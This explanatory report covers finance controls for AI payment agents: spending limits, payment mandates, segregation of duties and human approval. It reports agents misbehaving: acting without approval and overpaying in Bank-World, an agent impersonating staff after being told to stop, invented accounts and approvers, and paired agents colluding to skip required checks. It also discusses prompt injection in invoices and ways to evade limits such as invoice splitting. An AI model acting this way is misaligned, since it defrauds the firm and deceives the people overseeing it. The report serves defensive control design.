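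Least privilege is harder to apply to agents than to bots. GSA's security staff could work out a bot's permissions from its workflow because they knew the steps in advance. An agent chooses its steps as it goes, so the firm has to predict which tools it will need and may well allow too many. Excess permissions are also more dangerous with an agent. A payables bot that has permission to edit the vendor master file won't use it unless someone rewrites the script or takes over the account, but an agent could use it because of a misreading, a hidden instruction or an aim of its own.

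A firm can apply change control to an agent's new prompts, tools and spending limits, as it does to a new version of a bot's script, but not to a model update that the vendor makes without asking. Bots have a milder form of this problem because they can fail when another program's screens change. A bot that can't find a button will often stop, whereas an agent with an updated model may keep paying invoices but make different mistakes. If the vendor offers fixed model versions, the firm can stay on one and test the next before switching.

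Testing a script once and relying on it until someone changes it is the practice that transfers worst to AI agents. Auditors use similar reasoning when they rely on automated controls. The practice works for bots because a bot treats the same input the same way every time, as long as the programs around it stay the same. If the payables bot has a faulty rule for freight charges, it will get every invoice with such a charge wrong. A single test invoice with a freight charge will expose the fault, and once someone corrects the rule, it stays corrected.

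Suppose that an agent gets 5% of those invoices wrong, with no pattern to the errors. It would pass a single test 95% of the time. The firm would need 59 tests for a 95% chance of seeing at least one error, since 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 5%. At an error rate of 0.5%, it would need 598. The firm would have to repeat all the tests for each new model version, and finding an error would not prevent the next one. Under its 2023 policy, GSA allowed bots that used AI or machine learning only by exception, with additional approval from the bot program's security manager and the agency's chief information security officer.

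### Whether organizations kept the simpler controls

Evidence beyond GSA is thin, but it mostly suggests that organizations struggled with bot controls. Eulerich and colleagues summarize interviews with auditors, IT specialists and others. Many organizations in these interviews, including Fortune 500 companies, reported security weaknesses, uncontrolled growth in the number of bots, and lost knowledge of how the automated work was done. Such interviews can identify common problems but can't show what share of firms have them.

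Government agencies found it particularly difficult to give each bot its own identity. GSA's *Are You Securing Your Digital Workforce* (2021) describes agencies that gave bots system or group accounts with excessive privileges. GSA's *Digital Worker Identity Playbook* explains that the teams installing the bots were sometimes unable, or not authorized, to get individual accounts for them. In the private sector, Security Magazine's *New CISO View Report Highlights the Importance of Risk Reduction* (2020) reports that fewer than half of organizations had a strategy for managing powerful accounts in technologies such as RPA. That figure comes from CyberArk, which sells software for managing such accounts. Public companies may do better with bots that affect their financial statements, because management has to assess controls over financial reporting every year.

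A firm that never reviewed its bots' logs could still rely to some extent on the scripts doing the same thing each day. If it replaced the bots with agents, it would lose that protection, and the logs would be longer and harder to interpret. The controls that failed at GSA depended on staff to keep reading logs, updating plans or closing accounts. When the agency defended its program, it pointed instead to technical restrictions that it said made it impossible for a bot to delete thousands of records by mistake before anyone noticed. The auditors did not report testing that claim. If it is true, the restrictions would have worked even when nobody looked at the logs.

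## Spending limits enforced outside the agent

A spending limit that a separate system enforces is the payments equivalent of GSA's technical restrictions on its bots. It is much stronger than the same limit written into an agent's instructions.

Suppose the example firm wrote "never pay an invoice above $5,000" in its agent's prompt, the text that tells the model what to do. The model would usually comply, but text hidden in a supplier's invoice could override the instruction. The model could also misread an amount or lose count of the day's spending, and a model with an aim of its own could ignore the limit. If the agent can pay directly, no other control would stop the payment.

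With an enforced limit, the agent can only request a payment. Another system holds the bank login or signing key, and fixed code in that system rejects any request above the limit, whatever caused it. This protection disappears if the agent can get the login or key. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security for agents that buy and sell, warns that prompt injection can lead an agent to reveal or misuse its credentials.

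### How Fireblocks checks an agent's payments

Fireblocks, a company that stores digital assets for businesses and signs their transactions, runs a system of this kind. Agents use it to pay through x402, a protocol for buying web resources such as data feeds, named after the web's "Payment Required" status code, 402. They commonly pay in USDC, a digital token designed to be worth one dollar. Fireblocks' *x402 Agent* describes the sequence:

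1. The agent requests the data from the seller's server.
2. The server replies with code 402 and a list of payment options.
3. The agent chooses an option, drafts a payment authorization and asks Fireblocks to sign it.
4. Fireblocks' policy engine, a program that applies the firm's rules, checks the request. The rules can cap each payment, cap total spending per hour or day, and restrict who receives the money. Above a threshold the firm chooses, a designated person has to approve the payment on a phone.
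5. If the request passes, Fireblocks signs the authorization, and the agent sends it to the seller.
6. A payment service working for the seller verifies the signature and settles the payment on the blockchain, and the server delivers the data.

The agent has no signing key for the money and does not enforce the spending limit itself. Fireblocks runs the spending checks, so they still apply if an attacker takes over the computer that runs the agent. Fireblocks advises firms to give the agent a login that can request signatures from only one vault (the account that holds the money) and cannot edit the spending rules. It also recommends requiring two people to approve any rule change, because one compromised administrator could otherwise quietly raise the spending limit.

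The vault's balance also limits spending and doesn't depend on any rule, so Fireblocks recommends keeping it small and topping it up on a schedule. If a firm put $500 in the vault and set a daily cap of $100, a hijacked agent would need five days to empty it. Staff who noticed on the second day would save at least $300.

A firm can still configure these controls badly. Without a spending rule, a funded vault pays whatever the seller asks. One optional setting makes the agent's payment tool show a preview and wait for a second call to confirm before it requests a signature. A misbehaving agent could probably make the second call itself, so this setting is much weaker than approval on someone's phone. Under one payment scheme, the signature lets the seller take any amount up to a maximum, so the spending cap has to apply to that maximum, not the expected price.

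Fireblocks' *About Policies* also treats signing a typed message, which is how x402 payments work, as a different operation from an ordinary transfer. The fields that a rule can check depend on the operation. A firm that wrote its cap only for transfers might therefore leave x402 payments uncapped, so it should test the cap with an oversized request. Mistakes can be costly because these transfers are irreversible. The documentation explains how the controls should work, but it comes from the seller and doesn't replace an independent test.

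### Agent cards and signed mandates

Payment cards offer a more familiar outside check, because the card's issuer approves or declines each purchase. *SoK* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of blockchain payments between agents, describes Mastercard Agent Pay, which gives an agent a substitute card credential with limits on its use. The card network authorizes each purchase separately, which Zhang and colleagues consider too cumbersome for frequent small payments. This matters for an agent buying thousands of data queries, but much less for one paying 192 invoices a day. A greater weakness for the example firm is that an issuer usually doesn't see the purchase order, so it can't tell whether the firm needed the goods.

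The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, adds signed digital documents, called mandates, that prove what the agent's owner authorized. The seller verifies a checkout mandate, which covers the goods. The parties that handle the payment, such as the card network, verify a payment mandate, which covers the money. Both mandates contain a hash, a short code computed from the seller's signed order. If anyone changes the order, the hash no longer matches.

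An owner who is present sees the final order and signs the mandates for it, while one who will be absent signs "open" mandates that set conditions in advance. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of buying a pair of shoes when the price drops below $100. The agent later uses its own key to sign "closed" mandates for a specific order, and the verifiers check that order against the owner's conditions. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires these checks to run in deterministic code because it treats the agent as a potential attacker.

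AP2's *Payment Mandate* lists the conditions an owner can set, including allowed payees, a range of amounts, a total budget and how often the agent may reuse the mandate. A verifier can check the payee and amount from the documents it receives, but to check the budget it also needs a record of earlier payments under the same mandate. Under AP2, agents are not supposed to present another open mandate until they receive a rejection of the previous one. Because AP2 treats the agent as untrusted, it can't rely on the agent to follow this rule, so someone else has to track the payments. FARIGATE, whose software checks AP2 mandates, records budget conditions but lists enforcing them across payments as future work.

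Unlike a private policy engine, AP2 lets sellers and card networks check the owner's conditions themselves and keep the mandates as evidence for disputes. It is less suited to supplier invoices, because it started with cards and its documentation lists real-time bank transfers as planned. In early 2026, Mao and colleagues found no widely adopted reference implementation.

### Reserving the balance before paying

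In *Provable Authority*, Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026) show how a budget can fail even when a single system tracks the spending. They are executives at ChainIT, which sells the system they describe. In their hypothetical example, a company called Acme lets an agent pay approved cloud-service vendors up to $5,000 per payment and $25,000 a month.

The agent proposes paying a $3,800 invoice. Fixed code checks the vendor, the amount and the agent's authority, then reserves $3,800 of the monthly budget so that no other payment can use it. The system issues a single-use credential tied to the exact payment details, including the destination account. The software that submits the payment recomputes a hash from the actual instruction and pays only if the hash matches the credential.

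Later in the month, $5,000 of the budget remains and two requests for $4,000 arrive together. Each is within the limit on its own, but the budget can cover only one. The table compares a system that deducts money only after payment with one that checks the budget and reserves the money in one step.

| Event | Check now, deduct after payment | Check and reserve in one step |
|---|---|---|
| Before the requests | $5,000 left | $5,000 left |
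| System checks request A | Finds $5,000 and approves | Finds $5,000, approves and reserves $4,000 |
| System checks request B | Still finds $5,000 and approves | Finds $1,000 and refuses |
| Result | $8,000 paid, $3,000 over budget | $4,000 paid, $1,000 left |

The check and the reservation have to be atomic, meaning no other request can read the balance between them. This matters more for agents than for clerks, because a firm can run many copies of an agent at once. Suppose the example firm ran 20 copies, and each requested $5,000 when only $5,000 of the daily cap remained. If all 20 requests read the balance before any deduction, the firm would pay $100,000. This could happen by chance, or because an attacker or an agent sent the requests together on purpose.

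A reservation also needs a rule for payments whose outcome is unknown. If the connection drops after the agent's system submits a payment, the bank may or may not have received it. Blackburn and colleagues require the system to look up the original payment before trying again, because an automatic retry could pay the same invoice twice. Dakota, a payments company, applies a similar idea to scheduled payments by reporting how much of a budget an agent has spent, committed and has left.

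In the last part of the example, the agent proposes a $50,000 payment to a new vendor. It can prepare the payment but not make it. Acme's finance director and a second person must both approve the exact payment. If anyone changes the bank account after that, both approvals no longer apply. The agent's limits remain $5,000 per payment and $25,000 a month even after the two people approve.

It makes sense to leave the agent's limits unchanged after an approval, because the two approvers judged one purchase and may not know how reliably the agent handles others. If their approval also raised the agent's limit to $50,000, a fraudster could get one genuine large invoice approved and then send false ones that nobody would review. A firm that wants to give its agent more authority should decide that separately, through the process it uses for other rule changes.

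These controls ensure that the payment matches what the firm authorized, but the firm may have authorized it because of a lie. Blackburn and colleagues acknowledge that their system does not stop someone from deceiving an authorized person about an invoice. An approved vendor could deceive Acme's agent in the same way with a false $3,800 bill.

### What each kind of limit stops and misses

The table applies common limits to the example firm. Some of the figures are the firm's actual limits, and others are possible additions.

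| Limit | Example | What it stops | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-payment limit | $5,000 | One transfer of $50,000 | Ten transfers of $5,000 |
| Period cap | $250,000 a day | A burst of payments that would exceed the total | Bad payments within the day's unused room, repeated day after day |
| Payee list | Only suppliers on the vendor master file | Payments to an outsider's account | Duplicate or inflated bills from a listed supplier, and false bank details on the list itself |
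| Per-payee cap | $10,000 a month for each supplier | Repeated payments to one supplier | Payments spread across many suppliers |
| Category limit | Office supplies only | A payment to a jeweler | The wrong goods from a seller in an allowed category |

How a firm combines these limits matters as much as the amounts. Coinbase's *CDP Wallet Policies* gives an example of two rules for a cryptocurrency wallet. One allows any payment of up to 1 ether, and the other allows payments of up to 2 ether to addresses on an approved list. A payment only has to satisfy one rule, so the list doesn't restrict payments of 1 ether or less. Under those two rules alone, an agent could repeatedly send 1 ether to an address that isn't on the list. To apply the list to every payment, the firm has to include it in both rules.

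Per-payee caps can also let an agent's total spending authority grow unnoticed. If the example firm capped each of 20 suppliers at $10,000 a month, its agent could pay them up to $200,000 a month in total. Adding five suppliers would raise that total to $250,000 without anyone changing a dollar limit. Dakota therefore requires a ceiling on combined spending or on the number of payments whenever a customer adds a payee to an agent's mandate.

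Tight limits also stop legitimate payments and create work for approvers. Mao and colleagues recommend permissions tied to a narrow task over standing authority to use a whole account. For the chair order, the example firm could authorize one payment of up to $4,000 to that supplier, expiring after 60 days. The agent would have no authority left for unrelated purchases, but each order would need a new permission. Fixed-rule software could issue these permissions from approved purchase orders, provided the agent couldn't create or edit the orders.

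### Sequences of permitted payments

Zhang and colleagues argue that payment authorization checks individual transactions and can't reliably assess a sequence of them. An agent could follow its rules on every payment and still spend more than its owner intended by repeating, splitting or carefully timing payments. Several agents could also divide the spending among themselves. Most of the causes Zhang and colleagues discuss involve outsiders, such as prompt injection or a stolen key, but an agent with its own aim could use the same methods.

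Suppose the example firm's agent tried to buy $20,000 of equipment that no manager would approve. A single invoice would need a person's approval, but the agent could split the purchase into five $4,000 invoices, each under the $5,000 limit. On an average day, the total would also fit within the $58,000 left under the daily cap.

However, Zhang and colleagues somewhat overstate the problem when they say that existing policies do not capture cumulative spending, because their own classification includes policies with cumulative limits and rate limits. Fireblocks' period caps are one example. A $10,000 monthly cap per supplier would stop the third of the five invoices, and a payee list would stop the agent from moving the rest to an unknown supplier. To avoid both controls, the agent would need several approved suppliers willing to send suitable bills. If the firm runs more than one agent,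 it also needs a cap on their combined spending, because otherwise each new agent raises the total that can be spent.

Even with these limits, a policy engine can't determine what payments are for. Five $4,000 invoices from one supplier could be an attempt to avoid approval or five deliveries under a properly approved contract, and the amounts, dates and payee could be the same in both cases. The firm can separate some of these cases by limiting total payments under each purchase order, as long as a person approved the order. In the remaining cases, someone has to judge whether the purchases make sense together.

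Zhang and colleagues propose that future systems track an agent's behavior, including how much it spends, how often and with whom, and tighten its permissions when that behavior changes. This could catch a sudden run of payments just below $5,000. It would be less effective against an agent that increased its spending slowly, and could block legitimate payments in a busy season. The survey includes no test of the proposal, so these behavior-based limits are better treated as an addition to fixed caps than as a reason to loosen them.

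### Purchases that give an agent new powers

A payment can satisfy every spending rule and still give an agent powers that nobody meant it to have. In *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (2026), Zhu and Wang describe an agent that has permission to spend $20 on one isolated, read-only computing server. The price, order and delivery receipt are all correct, and the firm has lost at most $20, but the server comes with an administrator credential and can affect outside systems.

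Zhu and Wang point out that two purchases can produce identical payment records even though one delivers a read-only server and the other an administrator credential. A program that checks only those records has to treat both the same way, so it will either allow the dangerous one or block the safe one. To distinguish them, it needs evidence of what the provider delivered, not just better payment records.

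An agent can gain some new powers without spending money. In another of Zhu and Wang's cases, an agent uses four aliases to sign up for four free computing services when its owner intended to allow only one. Refunds can cause a similar problem. If a provider refunds $20 but the credential keeps working, a budget that restores the $20 treats the purchase as undone, although the agent can still use the credential.

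A payables agent could also acquire new ways to spend. If it opened a store account with 30-day credit, it could order $20,000 of goods without making a payment, and the debt would not count toward the daily cap until the bill arrived. It might also buy $4,000 of prepaid credit from a marketplace on the firm's payee list, then spend the credit with sellers who are not on the list. The firm's policy engine would check only the payment to the marketplace.

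Zhu and Wang's solution is to quarantine a purchased resource until a separate system has checked it. That system reads the provider's records to establish what the resource can do. It then compares those powers with the agent's existing ones, because permissions that are harmless separately can be dangerous together, such as permission to read confidential data and permission to publish online. If the resource passes, the agent gets a restricted way to use it and never sees the underlying credential. The system checks each protected use again.

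In tests of its logic, the design accepted all 20 harmless sequences of events and rejected all 40 unsafe ones. Zhu and Wang also ran 18 staged cases that could end in starting a software container. Both harmless cases finished, and none of the 16 unsafe cases started an unauthorized container. Because they chose the cases in advance, these results show that the design handles known problems, not that it would catch whatever a capable agent might try. Their safety proofs also assume that every purchase and every later use goes through the checking system, but an agent with an ordinary web browser could sign up for a service without going through it.

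Few finance departments could build such a system for supplier invoices, but they could apply the same idea by sorting purchases by what they deliver. The example firm could let its agent buy chairs without approval but require a person to approve cloud services, prepaid balances and any new account, even when they are free. It would also need to block sign-ups outside the purchasing system. When it cancels a service or receives a refund, someone should confirm that the credential no longer works. A firm that checks only whether its money came back could leave access open, as GSA did with its retired bots.

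## Segregation of duties between AI agents: Anthropic's shop experiment

Spending limits cap how much an agent can pay, but they don't stop it from paying money the firm doesn't owe. Firms have usually guarded against such payments through segregation of duties, in which one person requests a payment and another approves it. A firm that automates both jobs may want to keep this separation by giving each job to a different agent.

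Segregation of duties works among people partly because it makes fraud harder to organize. Suppose a clerk at the example firm wants to pay a $4,000 bill for chairs that never arrived. The approver gains nothing unless the clerk shares the money, and could lose a job and a reputation. The clerk therefore has to recruit the approver, who may report the attempt. The approver also catches some honest mistakes, because someone who did not prepare the paperwork may notice what the clerk overlooked.

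Dividing duties between two copies of the same model offers much less protection than dividing them between two employees. Neither copy has a job to lose. If training has left the model with an unauthorized aim, both copies may share it, and neither has to recruit the other. If an outsider hides an instruction in an invoice that both copies read, both may follow it.

### How much another checker helps

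Suppose two checkers each miss 10% of bad payments. If their misses are independent, 1% of bad payments (0.10 × 0.10) get past both. If their misses always coincide, 10% get past both, and the firm gains nothing from the second check. In general, the chance that both miss a bad payment is p² + rp(1 − p), where p is each checker's miss rate and r is the correlation between their misses.

The table applies this formula to 100 bad invoices a year, averaging $4,000 each.

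| Correlation between misses | Both checkers miss | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 1% | $4,000 |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | $22,000 |
| 1 (always coincide) | 10% | $40,000 |

A 10% miss rate may not be pessimistic for current models. *Beyond the All-in-One Agent* (2026) tested agents in specialized office roles. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 88% as a finance approver and 77% as a procurement approver, while GPT-5.4 scored 85% and 73%. The approvers could also reject requests or ask for documents, so their errors may include refusing good requests as well as approving bad ones.

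### Project Vend

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tried something close to this arrangement in a small shop. In 2025, it and Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation company, put an agent called Claudius in charge of a fridge and some baskets of snacks in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Claudius, which ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7, chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers, mostly Anthropic employees, over Slack.

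Anthropic reported that the shop lost money. Claudius sold metal cubes for less than it had paid and let customers talk it into discounts and free items. For a time, it told customers to send payments to an account it had made up. An employee questioned the 25% staff discount because almost all the customers were staff. Claudius announced a plan to end discount codes but was offering them again within days. These incidents were errors or the result of manipulation by customers, and they are not evidence that Claudius had an aim of its own.

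In the next phase, described in Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), the company moved Claudius to Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. It also added a "CEO" agent called Seymour Cash, which set sales targets and told Claudius that all financial decisions required Seymour Cash's approval. Claudius still could not pay suppliers and had to ask a person to make purchases. The experiment therefore tested an agent's approval of discounts, refunds and credits more than its approval of supplier invoices.

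The sums were small. In one message, Seymour reported revenue of $2,649.20 against a quarterly target of $15,000. By late August 2025, seven vending machines run by Andon Labs' agents at several companies had made just over $14,000 in total sales, according to Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025).

After Seymour's arrival, the number of discounts fell by about 80% and free items halved. Seymour refused more than 100 of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently but granted about eight times as many, which implies that it approved about 89% of requests. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Anthropic points out that both gave up the entire revenue from a sale, whereas a discount gives up only part of it. Some of the leniency may have moved from discounts to refunds and credits.

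The shop's finances did improve. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* describes a chart of weekly results from March to December 2025, with heavy losses in April and May and consistent profits from October. Anthropic suggests that the shop may have become profitable in spite of Seymour, and gives more of the credit to procedures. Claudius had to check prices and delivery dates with research tools before quoting them, and its inventory system now showed what each item had cost. Anthropic also thinks it helped to give custom merchandise to a separate agent, Clothius, so that Claudius could concentrate on food and drinks. Clothius did not check Claudius's decisions, though.

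Nobody can tell from this experiment how much any one change helped. Anthropic changed the models, instructions, tools and number of agents over the same period, without clearly separating the phases. Customer behavior changed too, because employees grew tired of pressing Claudius for deals. Anthropic did not run a comparison shop with the same tools but no CEO.

The approval ratio is also hard to interpret, because an approver that grants 89% of requests could be careless or could be receiving mostly reasonable requests. To measure Seymour's value as a control, Anthropic would have needed to plant requests it knew were bad and count how many Seymour refused. It would also have needed to count the requests Claudius never made because it expected a refusal.

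### What the approving agent failed to check

The clearest failure involved a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Neither Claudius nor Seymour saw a problem, and Seymour called the idea "brilliant." An employee then pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts, and Seymour canceled the plan. Anthropic says Seymour shared many of Claudius's blind spots, as one would expect from two agents built on the same model.

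Andon Labs describes a similar exchange between agents running on Claude 4 Sonnet. An operations agent claimed that selling gym memberships could bring in more than $500 a month with "zero risk." The CEO agent enthusiastically repeated both claims, although the operations agent had only begun its research. When an approver repeats the requester's claims, its approval adds no evidence that they are true.

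Over months of operation, Andon Labs never saw an operations agent try to overrule or sidestep a CEO agent's decision. But in Project Vend, staff persuaded Claudius that an employee named Mihir had been elected CEO, and the experiment's overseers had to step in to restore Seymour as CEO. A payment system should identify approvers by their login or signing key, because an agent can be talked into accepting the wrong person as an approver.

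The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1313* records that The Wall Street Journal installed a Claude-based vending agent in its newsroom in mid-November 2025. The business ended more than $1,000 in the red, according to PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI*. A secondhand account, *Anthropic's AI vending machine turns communist and gives everything for free*, says that Seymour, the extra agent, restored normal prices until journalists used fake documents to get everything made free again. If that account is right, Seymour delayed the loss but had no independent way to check the documents.

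An agent may invent a control. When an Andon Labs founder asked who made sure prices were fair, an agent running on gpt-oss-20b described a four-person pricing team. It gave their names and claimed that at least two of them reviewed every change, but none of these people existed. An auditor therefore needs to confirm that someone approved a payment by checking a record the agent can't write to.

### Experiments with more money and newer models

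Andon Labs has since given agents larger budgets. In April 2026, it opened a shop in San Francisco run by an agent called Luna, which used Claude Sonnet 4.6 for text. Luna received $100,000 and a debit card. *On Running a Real Business*, a post in the agent's name, lists Luna's access to the bank account, purchasing, inventory and sales data, a combination that segregation of duties would normally prevent.

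Accounts of the result conflict. Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000* reported that Luna was down $62,000 after four months, while etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026) reported that just over $60,000 of the budget remained after five. Neither figure shows how much money was diverted, because the shop also had ordinary costs, including rent of $7,500 a month. Luna performed poorly as an approver. Entrepreneur reports that it granted every request for time off, including some that left the shop without staff and forced it to close.

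A café in Stockholm had similar trouble with purchasing. Its agent, Mona, ran on Google's Gemini and started in mid-April 2026 with $21,000. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reported that Mona had spent more than $16,000 by May and taken in $5,700. Mona bought 3,000 rubber gloves, as well as canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. An Andon Labs employee suspected that Mona forgot earlier orders once they dropped out of the text the model could process at one time. Someone checking each order against the stock could have caught this. According to ynet's *הסיוט הגדול הגיע*, the company later switched Mona to GPT-5.5, which ordered less.

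Mona also wrote to alcohol licensing officials under the names of Andon Labs employees. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reports that Mona did so again, under another colleague's name, after being told to stop. An agent that does this could forge approvals at a firm that accepts them by email.

Fortune (2026) describes Andon Labs' shops and cafés as systems in which a lead agent directs other agents that handle purchasing, customers and logistics. This structure divides the work but doesn't necessarily segregate duties. If the purchasing agent carries out whatever the lead agent requests, the lead agent controls both the request and the purchase.

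*Bank-World* (2026) tested more systematically whether agents wait for approval. It gave four models simulated banking tasks that required approval for a specific action and amount through a review queue. Across nine tasks, Gemini broke this requirement in 17 of the 64 attempts in which it took the financial action, Sol in 13 of 63 and Opus in 11 of 61. Grok did not break it in any of its 67. Gemini acted without prior approval 12 times and exceeded the approved amount five times. An approval rule, like a spending limit, therefore needs to be enforced outside the agent.

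In five of eight attempts at a separate equipment-financing task, Opus paid two suppliers the full amounts outstanding instead of the authorized installments, overpaying them by a combined $21,320. All four models also damaged the review record. In 31 of 32 attempts, they replaced an existing note and dropped its statement that supporting materials were already attached for the person making the decision.

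### Conflicts spread across several agents

A firm can check every agent's permissions and still miss a conflict between them. In *Where agentic AI breaks enterprise controls and how to close the gap*, PwC consultants Acciarri and Sullivan (2026) describe an illustrative company with agents on four software platforms. One agent closes sales, another records revenue, a third buys outside services and a fourth adjusts commissions. Every agent stays within its permissions, but over nine months the company pays 87 commissions that each exceed the profit on the deal. None of the platforms shows the whole transaction.

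The same problem could arise in payables. Suppose the example firm added agents for ordering and receiving, and a dishonest supplier already on the vendor master file wanted payment for 40 chairs it would never send.

| Agent | What it has permission to do | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Ordering | Reorder goods worth up to $5,000 from approved suppliers | It reads the supplier's email about a supposed repeat order and creates a $4,000 purchase order |
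| Receiving | Record deliveries from carriers' notices | It reads a delivery notice that the supplier forged and records 40 chairs |
| Payables | Pay matching invoices of up to $5,000 | It finds that the order, receipt and invoice agree, and pays $4,000 |

This is a composite conflict, in which several agents together complete a transaction that no single party should control. The three-way match passes because the supplier provided the information behind all three documents. The agents don't have to collude or even exchange messages. Running each agent on a different model might help if one of them notices the forgery, but the match would still compare three documents that all rely on the supplier's information.

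Acciarri and Sullivan recommend tracing each transaction across platforms with shared identifiers and evaluating segregation of duties over the whole chain. For the chairs, a reviewer would start with the payment and check what evidence supported each document. The firm could add a human check to the chain by having a warehouse employee count the goods or requiring a manager to approve the order. Acciarri and Sullivan also advise firms to control the orchestration layer, the software that passes work between agents, as strictly as any other important financial system. Anyone who can use that software to instruct all three agents effectively holds all three duties.

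### Agents that stop checking each other

Agents may also start with separate duties and gradually stop performing them. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) tested this with pairs of agents that reviewed each other's checks of computer code. The rules allowed an agent to accept its partner's work only after reading the complete log. The log never fit in the short messages the agents could exchange, so the rules always required rejection. But agents earned points when their verdicts matched the true quality of the work, and the work was usually good, so accepting it usually earned points.

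Cahyono counted a round as collusive when both agents accepted anyway. For each of three models, he saved 15 histories in which this pattern had already formed, then continued each one under different conditions. The table shows the share of later rounds in which both agents accepted.

| Condition | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward continues | 83% | 100% | 100% |
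| Agents learn that the reward has stopped | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Reward continues, with a penalty and an audit message for each violation | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Reward stops and both agents lose their memory | 0% | 0% | 0% |

While the reward continued, replacing one agent with a different model did not reliably solve the problem, which returned within five rounds in 69 of 90 runs. When the reward stopped and a fresh copy of the same model replaced one agent, the new agent rejected every item. Dual authorization would therefore have blocked every item, even though the remaining agent often kept accepting.

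The most effective fix was to let the agents send complete logs, after which they accepted only two of 135 pieces of deliberately faulty work. This suggests that the agents had given up asking for paperwork they could never get, rather than conspiring. No agent stole anything, and because the rule was impossible to follow, the percentages are a poor estimate of how often payables agents would do the same. But the incentive is realistic. If 99% of invoices are valid, an agent scored on accuracy can get 99% by approving everything. A firm should instead score it on planted bad invoices, give it the original documents and start each review without memories of past approvals.

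Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2025) tested deliberate fraud in *When AI Agents Collude Online*. They told ten agents on a simulated social network to defraud 100 others. Agents running on DeepSeek-R1 defrauded 41% of their targets when they had a private channel for coordination, compared with 17% without one. Because the researchers ordered the fraud, the result doesn't show how often agents would choose to commit it. It does give firms a reason to restrict and record messages between requesting and approving agents.

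The study also suggests that an agent can usefully check another agent that runs on the same model. A monitor running on DeepSeek-V3 identified about 75% of the fraudulent DeepSeek-V3 agents and flagged none of the others. Blocking the agents it flagged reduced the share of victims from 15% to 3%. But this monitor had one narrow job and could see the fraudsters' public behavior, whereas an approver reading a well-forged invoice may have no such clues.

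### Choosing a checker

If a checker shares the paying agent's blind spots, the easiest replacement is a different model. The new model may resist a hidden instruction written for the paying agent's model, and it is less likely to share an aim that arose in one company's training. It can still make the same mistake, as all four models did with the review note in *Bank-World*, and how often models err together has to be measured separately. A different model helps more if the firm also gives it different evidence, such as the supplier's contract instead of the paying agent's summary.

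Fixed rules are better for anything the firm can state exactly. Seymour told Claudius to keep margins above 50%, but ordinary code could have rejected any price that fell short. In payables, fixed rules can cover the three-way match and the supplier's bank details. Code and language models make largely different mistakes, so the two checks complement each other. However, code can't detect fraud when all three documents match but contain the same false information.

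A person can investigate that possibility and has something to lose. Human checks also stopped some of the worst decisions in these experiments. At one of Andon Labs' vending machines, a customer impersonated an employee and persuaded the agent to resell MacBooks for $5 each, but the order never went through because a person had to make the final purchase. But human approvers also miss bad payments, and they can't realistically review every invoice.

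The firm can instead assign people to the few steps on which many payments depend. If suppliers requested three changes of bank details a day, confirming them by phone at 15 minutes each would take 45 minutes. Employees could also approve new suppliers and count a random selection of deliveries. Fixed code could check every invoice, and an agent on a different model could look for oddities that no rule covers. The delivery count is the most useful of these checks against the false chair order, because the supplier can't forge what an employee sees in the warehouse.

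## Human approval of payments: Citibank's mistaken transfer of 2020

Many firms that let agents handle invoices require a person to approve the larger payments. The example firm requires this for every invoice above $5,000. In August 2020, Citibank mistakenly sent lenders about $894 million, even though it had a stricter rule that required three people to review each transaction. The case involved no AI agent or attempted theft, but it went to trial, which produced an unusually detailed public record of what each approver did.

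### How the money left the bank

In 2016, a group of lenders lent the cosmetics company Revlon $1.8 billion. Citibank administered the loan, collecting Revlon's payments and passing them on to the lenders. *Citibank v. Brigade* (2022), the opinion of the federal appeals court for the Second Circuit, takes its facts almost verbatim from the trial judge, Jesse Furman. On August 11, 2020, five lenders were exchanging their shares of the loan for shares of a new one, so Revlon had to pay them the interest accrued so far. For administrative convenience, it decided to pay interest to all the lenders and sent Citibank the money. Lake (2025), in *Citigroup’s $81 trillion mistake is a warning*, puts the intended payment at $7.8 million.

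In Citibank's loan software, Flexcube, the easiest way to pay the interest on Revlon's loan, and perhaps the only one, was to enter the transaction as if Revlon were repaying the whole loan. Staff then had to direct the principal of about $894 million to a "wash account", which kept the money inside the bank.

Flexcube sent any payment out of the bank unless someone suppressed it. Furman found that Citibank's manual required staff to do this by entering the wash account in the Front, Fund and Principal fields. All three reviewers wrongly believed the Principal field was enough.

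| Role | Person | What they did | Why they missed the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maker | A contractor at Wipro, an Indian outsourcing company | Entered the wash account in the Principal field only | Thought the other two fields didn't matter |
| Checker | A Wipro team manager | Reviewed the entry and emailed the approver that the principal was going to the wash account | Had the same belief about the fields |
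| Approver | A senior Citibank manager in Delaware | Replied that it looked good and that the principal was going to the wash account | Had the same belief, and the email supported it |

At the last step, Flexcube displayed a warning that funds would leave the bank, without showing the amount. The staff expected the interest to leave the bank, so the warning looked normal. Citibank then paid the lenders the full principal from its own funds, three years before the loan was due. With the intended interest, the total was about $902 million, which is why some accounts give almost $900 million and others give more.

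All three approvers missed the error because they judged the entry by the same wrong rule, so the second and third reviews added no protection. Comparing the entry with information from outside the form would have exposed the error, because the outgoing total was more than 100 times what Revlon had sent. A hard-coded check could have made that comparison and stopped the payment.

### Two years to recover the money

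Citibank discovered the mistake the next day and asked for the principal back. Some lenders returned roughly $385 million, according to Fox Business' *Judge lets Revlon lenders keep Citi’s botched $500M payment*. Others refused to return about $500 million. They had a strong reason to keep it because investors thought Revlon was deeply insolvent and the loan was trading at 20% to 30% of face value.

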